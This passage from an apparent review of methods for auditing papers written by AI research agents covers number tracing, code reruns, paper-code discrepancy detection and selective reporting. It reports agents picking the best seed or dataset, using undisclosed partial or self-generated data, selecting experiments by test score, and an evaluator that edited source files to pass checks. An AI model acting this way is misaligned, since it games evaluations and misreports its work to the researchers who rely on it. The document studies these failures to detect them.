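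The team also tested the parts of the checker separately on all 211 real claims. The recall figures in the table are weighted, and the last column gives the share of deliberately shifted values that each rule accepted.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall | Shifted values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere | 208 | 158 | 76% | 100% | 87.4% |
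| Value occurs outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 77% | 100% | 71.7% |
| Context score only | 103 | 95 | 92% | 54% | 18.9% |
| Decoy test only | 120 | 104 | 87% | 51% | 3.8% |
| Context score and decoy test | 85 | 78 | 92% | 35% | 1.3% |

Measured against the human labels, adding the decoy test to the context score lowers recall from 54% to 35% and leaves precision unchanged. The reason to keep the decoy test is that it catches invented numbers. As the last column shows, the context score alone would accept a plausible number invented by an agent about one time in five, compared with about one time in eighty for the full checker. The labelled papers contain too few invented numbers to show this benefit. Someone who mainly wants to find misattribution would do better with the context score alone.

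Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tried comparing contexts by meaning instead of exact words, using a small language model that turns text into vectors. This version certified 21 numbers, while exact matching certified 57 at the same precision. Names in result files often differ by a short token, such as "std" for a standard deviation, and the vectors tend to blur these differences.

Some of this evidence is thin. The final test contained only 60 real claims, and every paper came from the same benchmark, where agents write in LaTeX and save most results as text. The checker would need changes to handle results stored in a database or in binary files.

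### A language model as the verifier

A language model can judge whether a sentence and an entry in a result file are about the same thing without counting words. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the passage from the paper and the three closest matches, and asked it for one of the four labels. The comparison below shows how it and the checker did on the 129 claims not used in tuning. Recall is unweighted here, which makes the checker look better than the 34% above.

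| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Both accept | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

On these figures the language model is the better verifier, since it finds almost every traceable number and is right as often as the checker when it accepts one. However, it accepts more unsupported numbers. Across all the labelled data, it accepted 19 of the 47 wrong-source numbers and none of the six that were not found, while the checker accepted 7 of these 53. The difference hardly matters in a paper whose numbers are mostly sound, but if many were misattributed, the language model would accept many more of them than the checker would.

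The two methods also make different mistakes, so they worked well together. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. Among the numbers that the checker did not certify, the language model labelled 50 as traceable, and 40 of them were. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review. The language model depended on the checker here, because it was given only the three entries that the checker's search had found. How well it would do with access to all the files is an open question.

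### Differences between agents

Across the whole benchmark, the checker finished 99 papers that contained suitable numbers, for a total of 14,577 numbers. Most of the papers missing from this count had result files too large for the time or storage limits.

| Agent | Papers checked | Numbers per paper | Certified | Untraced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 28 | 76% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 104 | 63% | 0.8% |
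| Kimi K3 | 15 | 130 | 17% | 6.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 11 | 159 | 17% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 151 | 14% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 236 | 12% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 140 | 9% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 104 | 8% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 179 | 8% | 3.2% |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap between the two OpenAI agents and the rest to how traceable their reported numbers are. They argue that the checker reads every agent's files equally well, because in the labelled sample it certified about half of the traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined. This argument is weak because they built the sample so that about 40% of it came from certified numbers, which pushes the two figures closer together.

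The table also conflicts with the assumption that the checker finds only a third of the traceable numbers in every agent's papers, because it then could not certify 76% of the numbers in any agent's papers. It must find a much larger share in the OpenAI agents' papers, so at least part of the gap comes from how easily the program can match their wording and file names. GPT-6 Astra also reports few numbers per paper, and sentences with fewer numbers get higher scores. This can't fully explain the gap, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 report equally many.

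Claude Opus 5.5 had unusually different results from the benchmark's official judge and the checker. The judge rated its integrity about as highly as that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers, even though 99% of its numbers occur somewhere in its files. The judge applied only two or three criteria about traceable numbers to each paper, so it probably looked at a few headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Claude Opus 5.5 reports those correctly and is less careful with the others. They examined 14 of its uncertified numbers, too few to settle the question, and found that some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, while the agent had calculated others during writing and never saved them.

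### When the files are wrong too

A certified number agrees with a recorded result, but the record may be wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested this with planted errors. The study used 74 small scientific programs whose output was known to be correct, each with a log, a results file and a short report that named the source of every number. Dong then made a faulty copy of each set. In 49 copies, the report, results and log disagreed with one another. In the other 25, the same wrong value appeared in all three, either a thousand times too large or 5% off.

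A program that checked each number against its stated source flagged all 49 inconsistent copies and none of the 25 consistent ones. A language model that read the same files flagged 23 of the 25 consistent copies, usually because it had worked out the answer from the code. It once calculated that a measure of the difference between two distributions should be 1, but the report gave 1,000. Two of its 23 objections came from calculation errors.

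The language model also flagged errors in 12 of the 74 correct sets. Eight of these were real mistakes Dong had made when building the files, such as a wrong unit label, and four were false alarms. The programs were small enough for a model to calculate the results itself, which it could not do for a long training run. The experiment also does not show how often agents write the same wrong value into all their files, because Dong planted the errors.

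An experiment can be flawed even if its log is correct. In the workshop paper with 57% overlap between its training and test data, every reported number could still have matched the log.

### Rerunning the code

The alternative to tracing a number is to rerun the experiment and compare the new output with the paper. This can reveal a value that someone typed into the log by hand. In Dong's study, rerunning the programs missed only four faults, all in results so close to zero that the change fell within the software's default tolerance.

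Rerunning an experiment requires working code and usually data, while tracing a reported number requires saved results. Research agents are often released with their code but without those results. Of the systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), 83% release their code, but only 38% release random seeds and execution records.

Agents have become good at rerunning code that already works. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents 39 tasks that involved reproducing results from published code. The best agent solved all of them, and the next four each missed one. The benchmark includes only code that its makers had confirmed would run.

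Nadgir and colleagues also found that 20 tasks in the previous version allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. An agent that does this only repeats the stored value and adds no new evidence. The most common cause of failure was a wrong metric or computation, in 18 of 56 cases, so an agent checking for misattribution can also commit it. Most of those 18 cases came from one piece of agent software.

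Rerunning an experiment to check a reported number requires the same care about sources as tracing the number to its original experiment. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) counts a new result as evidence only if its dataset, data split, metric and model all match the claim. Similarly, *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives no credit for a matching number if the method behind it is invalid or unclear.

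Under such rules, few papers yield usable evidence. Yue and colleagues had 28 papers with code. Their system completed at least one experiment for 14 of them and obtained valid evidence on at least one claim for 8. The average cost for a paper with a completed experiment was $14.40, or $3.20 for the model calls alone.

A rerun that gives a different result can also be hard to interpret. One of these papers reported an image-quality error of 368.72, and two reruns gave 392.46 and 390.18. The reruns were much closer to each other than to the reported number, but Yue and colleagues could not find the cause of the difference, and their system marked the claim as questionable rather than wrong.

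In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the largest test on agent-written work. They started with 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods. They set aside 92 as unverifiable, mostly because the data or the trained model was unavailable. Of the other 96, only 33 reproduced the reported numbers.

The remaining 63 do not all contain false results, since many reruns failed for practical reasons. One paper reported an image-quality score of 32.24, and the rerun reached 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so the full experiment could not run. Shen and colleagues count this as a blocked rerun, not a mismatch.

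In eight of the 33 successful repositories, the code produced the right numbers but did not match what the paper claimed about it. Rerunning the code alone would not have revealed these mismatches.

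## Comparing the described method with the code

A result can come from the run that a paper names and still not support the paper's claim, if the code in that run did not implement the method the paper describes. In the invented example, if the code never calls component X, the 83.0% is not evidence for X, even if a rerun reproduces it. Another team that follows the paper's description will then build an untested method.

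*Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), which deals with bioinformatics software, treats reproducing a result and comparing text with code as separate checks. Shen and colleagues point out that reading the code can show whether it matches the text, but not whether that version of the code produced the reported results.

Mismatches between the described method and the code are common in agents' work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reported a 52% failure rate on criteria that check whether paper and code agree. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analyzed 800 agent runs and found implementation discrepancies in 72% of them.

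### What counts as a discrepancy

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, define a paper-code discrepancy as a conflict in meaning between the method a paper describes and its implementation, such that the code does not faithfully reproduce the method. The conflict has to alter the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. They distinguish three kinds:

- A *difference* means that the code does a step in another way than the paper describes, for example with a different type of normalisation.
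- A *paper omission* means that the code contains an important component that the paper does not mention.
- A *code omission* means that the paper describes a step that is missing from the code.

In one of their examples, the paper and the code differ in a single formula. The paper describes a network that multiplies a layer's output by a learned quantity σ and then adds another, μ. The code first passes both quantities through a sigmoid function, which restricts them to between 0 and 1. As a result, the code can only shrink the output and shift it up by less than 1, whereas the network described in the paper can also enlarge the output or reverse its sign.

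The definition excludes routine engineering, such as adding a tiny number to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It also excludes default settings that differ from the paper if a user can select the paper's values, and bugs, which Baumgärtner and Gurevych regard as independent of the scientific description. Excluding bugs is too generous when judging a conclusion, because a bug can mean the results came from a different method than the one described, just as a deliberate change can. Shen and colleagues use a wider list that includes hard-coded results, synthetic data in place of the named dataset, modules that never run, and test data that leaks into training.

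### How many discrepancies language models find

Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected real discrepancies between papers and their code from two sources. The first was the public issue pages of 1,890 code repositories, where users report problems. A small language model picked 232 candidates from 10,636 issues, and the researchers kept 59. The second was 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper. GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates from these, and the researchers kept 65. Two language models then checked every case against the paper and the code, and the researchers settled disagreements. This left 92 discrepancies from 72 papers, nearly all in computer science. To cover other fields, GPT-5 planted 543 more by changing the code of 204 papers.

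Each of 22 models then received a paper with its code and had to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted discrepancies, but it was also the model that had planted them.

Code omissions, which are steps the paper describes but the code lacks, were the easiest to find because a model can check the code for each step in the paper. Paper omissions, which are important details in the code that the paper leaves out, were the hardest. Code is full of details that no paper needs to mention, so the model has to judge which of the undocumented ones matter. Recall also fell as the paper and code got longer.

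Some of the models' successes may come from having seen the papers in training. When the researchers withheld the paper, the leading models still found about half as many real discrepancies as they did with it, either because the code came with a summary of the paper or because the models remembered the paper from training. Most models also did worst on the newest papers. A model checking a newly generated paper could not have seen it in training.

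The models were more reliable when they reported something. For 20 papers, the researchers manually checked the reports that matched no known discrepancy and found that many were correct. Adding these to the known cases gave 129 discrepancies. GPT-5 found 51% of them with a precision of 88%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41% with a precision of 95%. The true recall is probably lower, because this total leaves out any discrepancies that both the models and earlier readers missed.

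The pool also averages more than six discrepancies per paper. This average can't be generalized to the whole literature, because the researchers picked the papers from a collection in which every paper had a known discrepancy. Still, human-written papers also contain mismatches between text and code, so we can't conclude that agents are worse from a count of mismatches in AI-written papers without a human baseline.

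### Searching in both directions

A model that starts from the paper's claims tends to miss whatever the paper leaves out. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that searches in both directions, from paper to code and from code to paper.

One agent splits the paper into small claims about the algorithm, model, loss function, data, training and evaluation. If a claim refers to other work ("we use the data split of..."), the agent looks that work up. A second agent searches the code for each claim and labels it matched, partial, mismatch or unfound.

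The second agent can interpret a general sentence too narrowly. If the paper only mentions "normalisation", the agent may assume one particular type and report a conflict when the code uses another. A third agent therefore compares each explanation with the paper and supplies a more precise description where the explanation goes beyond the text. A fourth agent then checks the code again. Two rounds are usually enough.

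**From code to paper.** Another agent uses guidance on what tends to matter in each category to search the code for notable steps that the first search did not cover. A different agent then drops the steps that are irrelevant to this paper and looks in the paper for a description of each remaining step. If it can't find one, the system reports a paper omission.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on the 92 real discrepancies. The table shows the GPT-5.4 results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

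| Method | Found, of 92 | False reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary prompt | 54 | 5 | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| One model, told to search both ways | 59 | 11 | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| Several agents, both ways, no safeguards | 69 | 24 | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude without the rechecking rounds | 69 | 10 | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| Dude without the relevance filters | 75 | 26 | 81.5% | 74.3% |
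| Dude | 74 | 5 | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Dude found 20 more discrepancies than a single model without making more false reports, and used only about 7% more text. Its filters removed 21 false reports and one real discrepancy. The precision figures leave out correct reports that were not among the 92 discrepancies. The single model's 58.7% is not directly comparable with the earlier 46.7%, because both the model and the judge were different.

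The two-way search explains only part of the gain. Averaged over four language models, recall rose most for paper omissions, by 28.5 percentage points, as expected. But it also rose by at least 19 points for the other two kinds. A search that starts from the code cannot find a step missing from the code, so dividing the paper into small claims and checking them one at a time must also help.

The team also tried Dude on 20 recent papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, where the models were less likely to have memorized reported problems. Dude found 45 valid discrepancies and the single model found 29, and each made 3 false reports. The total number of discrepancies in these papers is unknown, so recall can't be calculated.

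### Letting the evaluator run the code

Reading the code can reveal much that the manuscript doesn't show. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, lists 28 cases in which an AI reviewer opened the submitted code and used it to support or refute a claim. In one case, the code contradicted a central claim about reproducibility.

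Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that also runs the code. They tested it on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts responsible for it. MechEvalAgent works through pass-or-fail checklists and compares the plan, code, results and claims with one another. It then reruns the code and repeats the experiment without access to the report, and a separate agent compares the outcomes. Finally, it tests whether the finding holds for new models or data.

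The team applied MechEvalAgent to 30 projects, 20 by a research agent and 10 by people. Three of the authors evaluated the same projects with the same checklists, one person per project, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others.

In one of the other cases, a research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its explanation worked, but the paper didn't mention that the agent had used only the first 20 examples. The evaluator followed the written description and got 0.72. The human evaluator didn't notice the omission. In another project, a person caught an error that the evaluator missed. A value of +0.13 was reported as support for a finding across the whole task, but it came from the translation part alone.

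Agreement with the human evaluators was above 80%, but it dropped to about 45% when the evaluator could not run the code or could read only the report. This drop is weak evidence that running the code helps in comparing it with the described method. Many checklist items are about whether the code runs or the results repeat, which can't be checked without running the code, and agreement dropped most on those items.

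The evidence for the 51 extra problems is also limited because only the system's makers confirmed them. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, until the team restricted its access.

### The code audits at Agents4Science

In October 2025, Agents4Science, the first conference with AI systems as both main authors and reviewers, used automated audits to check submitted code. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the organisers accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions. The conference published the audit results with the reviews and scores on its *Paper Submissions* page. In the audits described here, Claude Code compared the submitted files with the paper's methods and results and assigned a level of concern.

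The most serious of these is Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 295, with the rating "critical". The paper reported quantum-mechanical calculations of the stability of new catalysts, but its code took the energies from a random number generator, and a comment labeled them mock results. Claude Code also found data files for the figures that nothing in the code could have generated, and it concluded that the paper's results came from somewhere else. The files don't show whether someone invented the results or submitted the wrong program.

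Submission 197 had the opposite problem. According to its *Code Audit Report*, the formulas, thresholds and selection rule in the code match the paper almost line by line. However, the folder for raw results contained only lists of file names, and Claude Code could not run the program without paid access to a language model, so the paper's numbers had no support. According to the *Code Audit Report* on submission 157, the paper's counts matched the output exactly, including the 7,271 conversation turns, but no code computed the reported rate of 17.2%.

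A fourth audit found a real fault but misjudged its effect. According to the *Audit Summary* for submission 213, the evaluation code used only the last layer of a trained network and skipped the two before it, so the reported results might not reflect what the network had learned. But by the audit's own figures, the last layer takes 64 inputs and the code supplied 14. Running the line once would have shown that it stops with an error instead of returning wrong values. The paper's evaluation results therefore cannot have come from this version of the code.

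The *Code Audit Report* on submission 284 contains a false alarm. Claude Code listed four model names in a configuration file, "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1", as a critical problem, saying that no such models existed "as of January 2025". It advised the human reviewers to ask whether the names were typos. The report is dated 14 October 2025, and OpenAI had released all four models by that August. Claude Code had apparently relied on its training data.

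The high rating for submission 284 did not depend on this alone, because the submission did lack its experimental results. Still, a reviewer who trusted the audit would have suspected that the tools were made up. This weakness most affects research on recent models, which research agents often write about. The audit report for submission 157 is even dated 2024, which is the wrong year. Giving the auditor the current date and requiring it to search the web before it declares something nonexistent should prevent most such errors. Bianchi and colleagues do not discuss the audits, so their overall accuracy is unknown.

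### Who decides what a paper may leave out

Methods sections leave out some details of the code, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych mention simplification for readability as one harmless cause of discrepancies. Every checker therefore needs a rule for what a paper may simplify, and these rules differ between checkers. *PaperDoctor* (2026), a tool that gives feedback on drafts, issues a warning if the paper names one optimiser and the configuration file names a closely related one, since the file may be out of date. It treats a component that is entirely missing from the code as an error.

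Dude uses a language model to make the decision based on what the paper is about. Liu and colleagues give the example of code that stores a network's values as 8-bit integers to save memory. A paper on model compression has to report this, but a paper on a new design for classification can leave it out. The judgement is sensible, but it depends on how the model interprets the paper's contribution.

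A more objective test is whether someone who follows the text gets the same result. *Read Paper Write Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild social-science results from the papers' descriptions, and traced the failures both to the agents and to papers that left out necessary details. By this test, the simplification of using only the first 20 examples mattered, because it changed the correlation from 0.72 to 0.66. The drawback is that someone has to rebuild the method, and a failed attempt does not by itself show whether the text or the builder was at fault.

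In the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, specialist scientists decided in advance which settings the agent had to keep fixed, so an agent that changed one could not treat the change as a minor detail. Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and grading criteria from the scientists' answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. A reviewer of an ordinary submission has no such specification, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych advise that an expert verify each automated flag before anyone draws conclusions about the quality of the research.

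## Selective reporting and undisclosed choices of data

A paper can pass all the checks described so far and still reach a wrong conclusion because it reports only part of the work. Every number may come from the right run and the method section may match the code, but the agent may have run the experiment ten times and reported only the best run, or tested on a convenient part of the data. The judge in Lee and colleagues' benchmark rarely recorded selective reporting, which is hard to spot.

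### What the best of many runs is worth

Suppose an agent trains the same program ten times, changing only the random seed, and the scores average 82.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The runs are equivalent, so the average is the fair summary of the method, but the best run will typically score about 82.8%.

If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n runs is

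E[best of n] = μ + σ·mₙ, where mₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The integral covers the case where one particular run scores x and the other n − 1 score below it, and the factor n accounts for the fact that any of the runs can be the highest. For ten runs, mₙ is about 1.54, so the best run exceeds the average by 1.54 × 0.5, or about 0.77 points, even with no real improvement.

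| Equivalent runs | mₙ | Expected lead of the best run, if σ = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

The first few runs bring most of the gain, so an agent doesn't need a huge search to produce a misleading result.

The expected gain also depends on what the agent selects. Suppose it tests on five datasets, and the scores on each vary independently by 0.5 points. If it picks the run with the best average, good luck on one dataset partly cancels bad luck on another, and the expected gain is 0.77/√5, or about 0.34 points. If it picks the best run separately for each dataset, the expected gain is 0.77 points on each, and therefore also on average. The resulting row of scores looks like the performance of one system, but probably no single run achieved all of them.

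Owen documented this kind of selection in InnovationEval, a 2026 case study. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise it, agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that fell outside the task's scope. A case study can't show how often research agents do this in general, but the result is what we would expect from picking the best of many runs that hardly differ.

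### Agents that believe their lucky results

Selection can also mislead the agent itself before it starts writing. An agent that tries changes and keeps those that improve its score is selecting for high scores at every step.

In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how often such wins are real by analysing the logs of 119 existing agent runs. For two of the three benchmarks, they could compare the agents' verdicts with logged results. In the nanoGPT speedrun, an agent tries to beat the record for training a small language model quickly. In Chip-Bench, it improves a hardware design that a hidden program grades. A language model extracted each verdict and a supporting quotation from the log, and a program checked that the quotation appeared there. An experiment counted as a true improvement if it beat the run's best result so far.

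| The agent's verdict | Truly improved, speedrun | Truly improved, Chip-Bench | Built on later, speedrun | Built on later, Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the speedrun, agents built later experiments on 91% of the results they read as improvements, but only 16% of those results were real improvements. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 started from a false improvement. Shi and colleagues attribute this to noise, because rerunning one configuration changed the result by more than most changes to the configuration did. The speedrun verdicts were still somewhat informative, since results that the agents dismissed were almost never improvements. On Chip-Bench, a verdict of "improvement" was uninformative, because experiments with no verdict did just as well.

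The 16% figure depends on a strict standard. An agent that calls a result better than its original baseline may be right even if an earlier result was better still. The logged results are also noisy, so some results counted as true improvements were probably luck, and some real improvements may have scored badly by chance. The 310 speedrun experiments come from no more than eight runs.

Still, such a process could produce a paper that lists a series of changes, each with a genuine score before and after, and mistakenly concludes that all of them helped. The scores would all match the logs, so someone would have to repeat the runs with and without each change to find the mistake.

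Shi and colleagues count picking a seed by its score as a form of reward hacking, manipulating the evaluation instead of doing the task. They used a detector to look for reward hacking in 91 runs of PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to train a small language model for a given test. OpenAI's agents rarely broke the rules, but in three of their four recorded violations they reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the best score. The detector flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the benchmark's own auditors had found cheating. The auditors were looking for test questions in the training data and for forbidden models, so this result doesn't measure how well the detector finds seed-picking.

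### Four controlled tests of two research agents

Readers of an ordinary paper can't easily tell whether an agent chose its data for a good reason, so Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah built a task in which they controlled everything. An agent had to develop a program that classifies sequences of coloured shapes as "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The task was new, so the language models could not have memorised it. They tested Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that carries out a person's research idea, and the second version of the AI Scientist, running a separate experiment for each of four possible failures.

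**Choosing easy datasets.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which ranged from very easy to very hard and were listed under random names, in random order, with the best earlier score on each. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of these it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist tended to pick datasets with high earlier scores. When the scores were shown, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when they were hidden. A paper based on those choices could report every score correctly and still make the method look more capable than it is.

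To check whether the systems had looked at the test data, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would agree with only 80% or 70% of the labels, so a clearly higher score would suggest the system had used the test labels in training. In most of the 20 runs per system, the score was below this ceiling or within a fraction of a point of it. One Agent Laboratory run reached 71.0% where the ceiling was 70%, and three AI Scientist runs reported 100%.

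The code showed a different cause. Agent Laboratory tested on only part of the data in the 71.0% run, and in another run it made up its own dataset to save time. It mentioned neither in its papers. The AI Scientist also used partial or synthetic data in five runs, and its papers did not always disclose this. Luo and colleagues concluded that neither system had peeked at the test data. In a short talk about the project, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that they had, but the run-by-run results don't support this.

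However, the ceiling can only reveal peeking that has a large effect. Several runs scored around 50%, no better than guessing, and a little help from the test labels would have left them well below 70%. The undisclosed datasets are a problem for readers even if no run peeked, because a score of 100% on data that the agent generated itself is no evidence about the dataset in the research question.

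The team invented two equally reasonable measures of accuracy to test whether the systems would report only the higher one. One measure gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many different colours. The researchers could make either measure come out lower by flipping the labels of particular sequences.

They found no such pattern, but the choice of measures was still arbitrary. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the less favourable one. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist reported neither in 16 of 40 runs, instead using others such as the F1 score or the training loss. Yang and colleagues had also found no selective reporting of metrics.

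**Selecting by test score.** Both systems use a language model to choose which of several experiments to pursue or report. The choice should depend on the training and validation results, because the test set is a fair test only if it played no part in the selection. Luo and colleagues had each system choose ten times in each of 20 projects, where the five candidate experiments ranked in the same order on every measure. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and had the systems choose again.

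| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the changed test scores, The AI Scientist picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results about half the time, more often than any other candidate. It never picked that candidate with the original scores. Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. A program that does badly on its own training data but very well on the test data should make a researcher suspect an error.

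This experiment shows how the systems select, but not how often their finished papers leave out the rejected candidates. Library Learning Space (2026), which reposts the start of a *Science* news story about a talk by Shah, calls the behaviour "p-hacking", or running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome. This is slightly too strong, because the candidates were five different pieces of work, not repeats of one experiment, and the researchers had rearranged the scores by hand. But a system that selects this way will still inflate its results, as calculated above, whenever its candidates are about equally good. Both systems also date from 2025 and ran on older language models, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

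Neither system was found to train on the test set, but in both, test scores influenced which experiment went forward. A simple technical fix is to withhold the test scores from the part of the system that selects experiments.

### Finding what a paper leaves out

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect the four failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 examples from the two systems' projects, half with the failure and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

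| Failure | Found, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage of test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The model was right 51.4% of the time with only the paper (guessing would have given 50%) and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated work.

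The design of the test partly explains the poor result for the paper alone. The two systems produced few or no natural cases of leakage and metric misuse, so the researchers planted them. For leakage, they changed the code and then the logs to match. If the text of the paper stayed the same, no reader could have detected the change from it. Selection by test score is a fairer comparison, where access to the logs raised the share of cases found from 32% to 67%. But the published prompt for this failure ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently a copying mistake. If the model received that question, it is unclear what its answers measured.

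A false-alarm rate of 27% would also be a burden in practice. If 10 out of 100 papers reported results selected by test score, the model would flag about 7 of them and about 24 of the other 90, so fewer than one in four flags would be correct. A newer model might do much better, but the study gives no evidence on this.

Even a complete record can be hard to use. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) had six language-model auditors examine the record of another research agent, Kosmos. Kosmos's report on astronomical data gave the coverage in one wavelength band as 58.7%, but the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of the auditors noticed the error. The relevant summary only pointed to another file that contained the true value. An auditor looking for unreported runs has a similar problem, since the runs may be scattered over many folders with nothing to mark which ones belonged to the same comparison.

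### Plans, run counts, repeated seeds and fresh test data

An auditor can spot omissions more easily with a list of what the paper should contain. If the agent writes a plan before the first run and cannot change it afterwards, anyone can compare the plan with the paper. For instance, the idea file for the AI Scientist's 2025 workshop paper listed tests on machine translation that do not appear in the manuscript.

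A useful plan has to settle the choices an agent could later make in its own favour. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) contains such a plan for comparing methods of training neural networks. It fixes in advance the training lengths at which the methods will be compared, and the settings and budget of a standard method used as the baseline. Runs that diverge or crash stay in the results, and nobody may drop a failed seed and average the rest. The agent then trains its final candidate from scratch, and the test results stay hidden until that candidate is frozen.

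Researchers can add tests that were not in their plan, as long as the paper labels them. Dong marks each test in the audit study as preregistered (planned in writing beforehand) or post hoc. One preregistered prediction was that, among coding errors every automated auditor had missed, the task description would more often be too vague to settle whether the code was wrong in scientific code than in general code, where the share was 77.2%. The observed shares, 4 of 7 and 13 of 19, were both lower than that, and the paper reports that the prediction failed. Without the written plan, this test would have been easy to leave out.

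**Reporting the number of runs.** Taking the best of several runs is acceptable if the reader knows about it. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, reports the best of three runs. If the runs differ only by chance, this raises the score by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and a reader who knows the standard deviation can correct for it. The benchmark counts only runs with a valid submission, so its scores show what an agent can achieve, not what it usually achieves. The software around an agent can count every run the agent starts, including those that crash, whereas a person may forget how many runs an experiment took.

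**Repeating with several seeds.** Repeating an experiment makes its result more reliable, while a run count helps readers judge how much to distrust it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that its own agents often skipped this step and ran experiments with a single seed. Averaging k runs divides the standard deviation by √k. In the earlier example, if each of the ten equivalent candidates were scored by its average over 16 runs, the best would lead by about 0.19 points instead of 0.77.

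*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) directly tests this remedy on a method that improves an AI agent in rounds and keeps a change only if the score goes up. Averaging 16 validation attempts per candidate, instead of using one, raised the mean final test score over 16 separate runs from 61.4% to 64.4%. The best final score rose more, from 64.8% to 72.7%, but the rise in the mean is safer to rely on because the best score is selected from many. Averaging requires 16 times as many validation attempts per candidate, which is practical for short tasks but often not for long training runs.

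**Testing on fresh data.** One of ten trained networks may score highest because it happens to suit the items in the test set. Testing on new items removes that advantage, but if the network is better than the other nine because of a fortunate seed, it will stay better on the new items. A good score on fresh data therefore supports a claim about that one network. To show that the method is better, the agent also needs to train with new seeds. Fresh data can serve as a test only once, because it becomes validation data if the agent adjusts its method after seeing the score.

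## Interpretations that the results do not support

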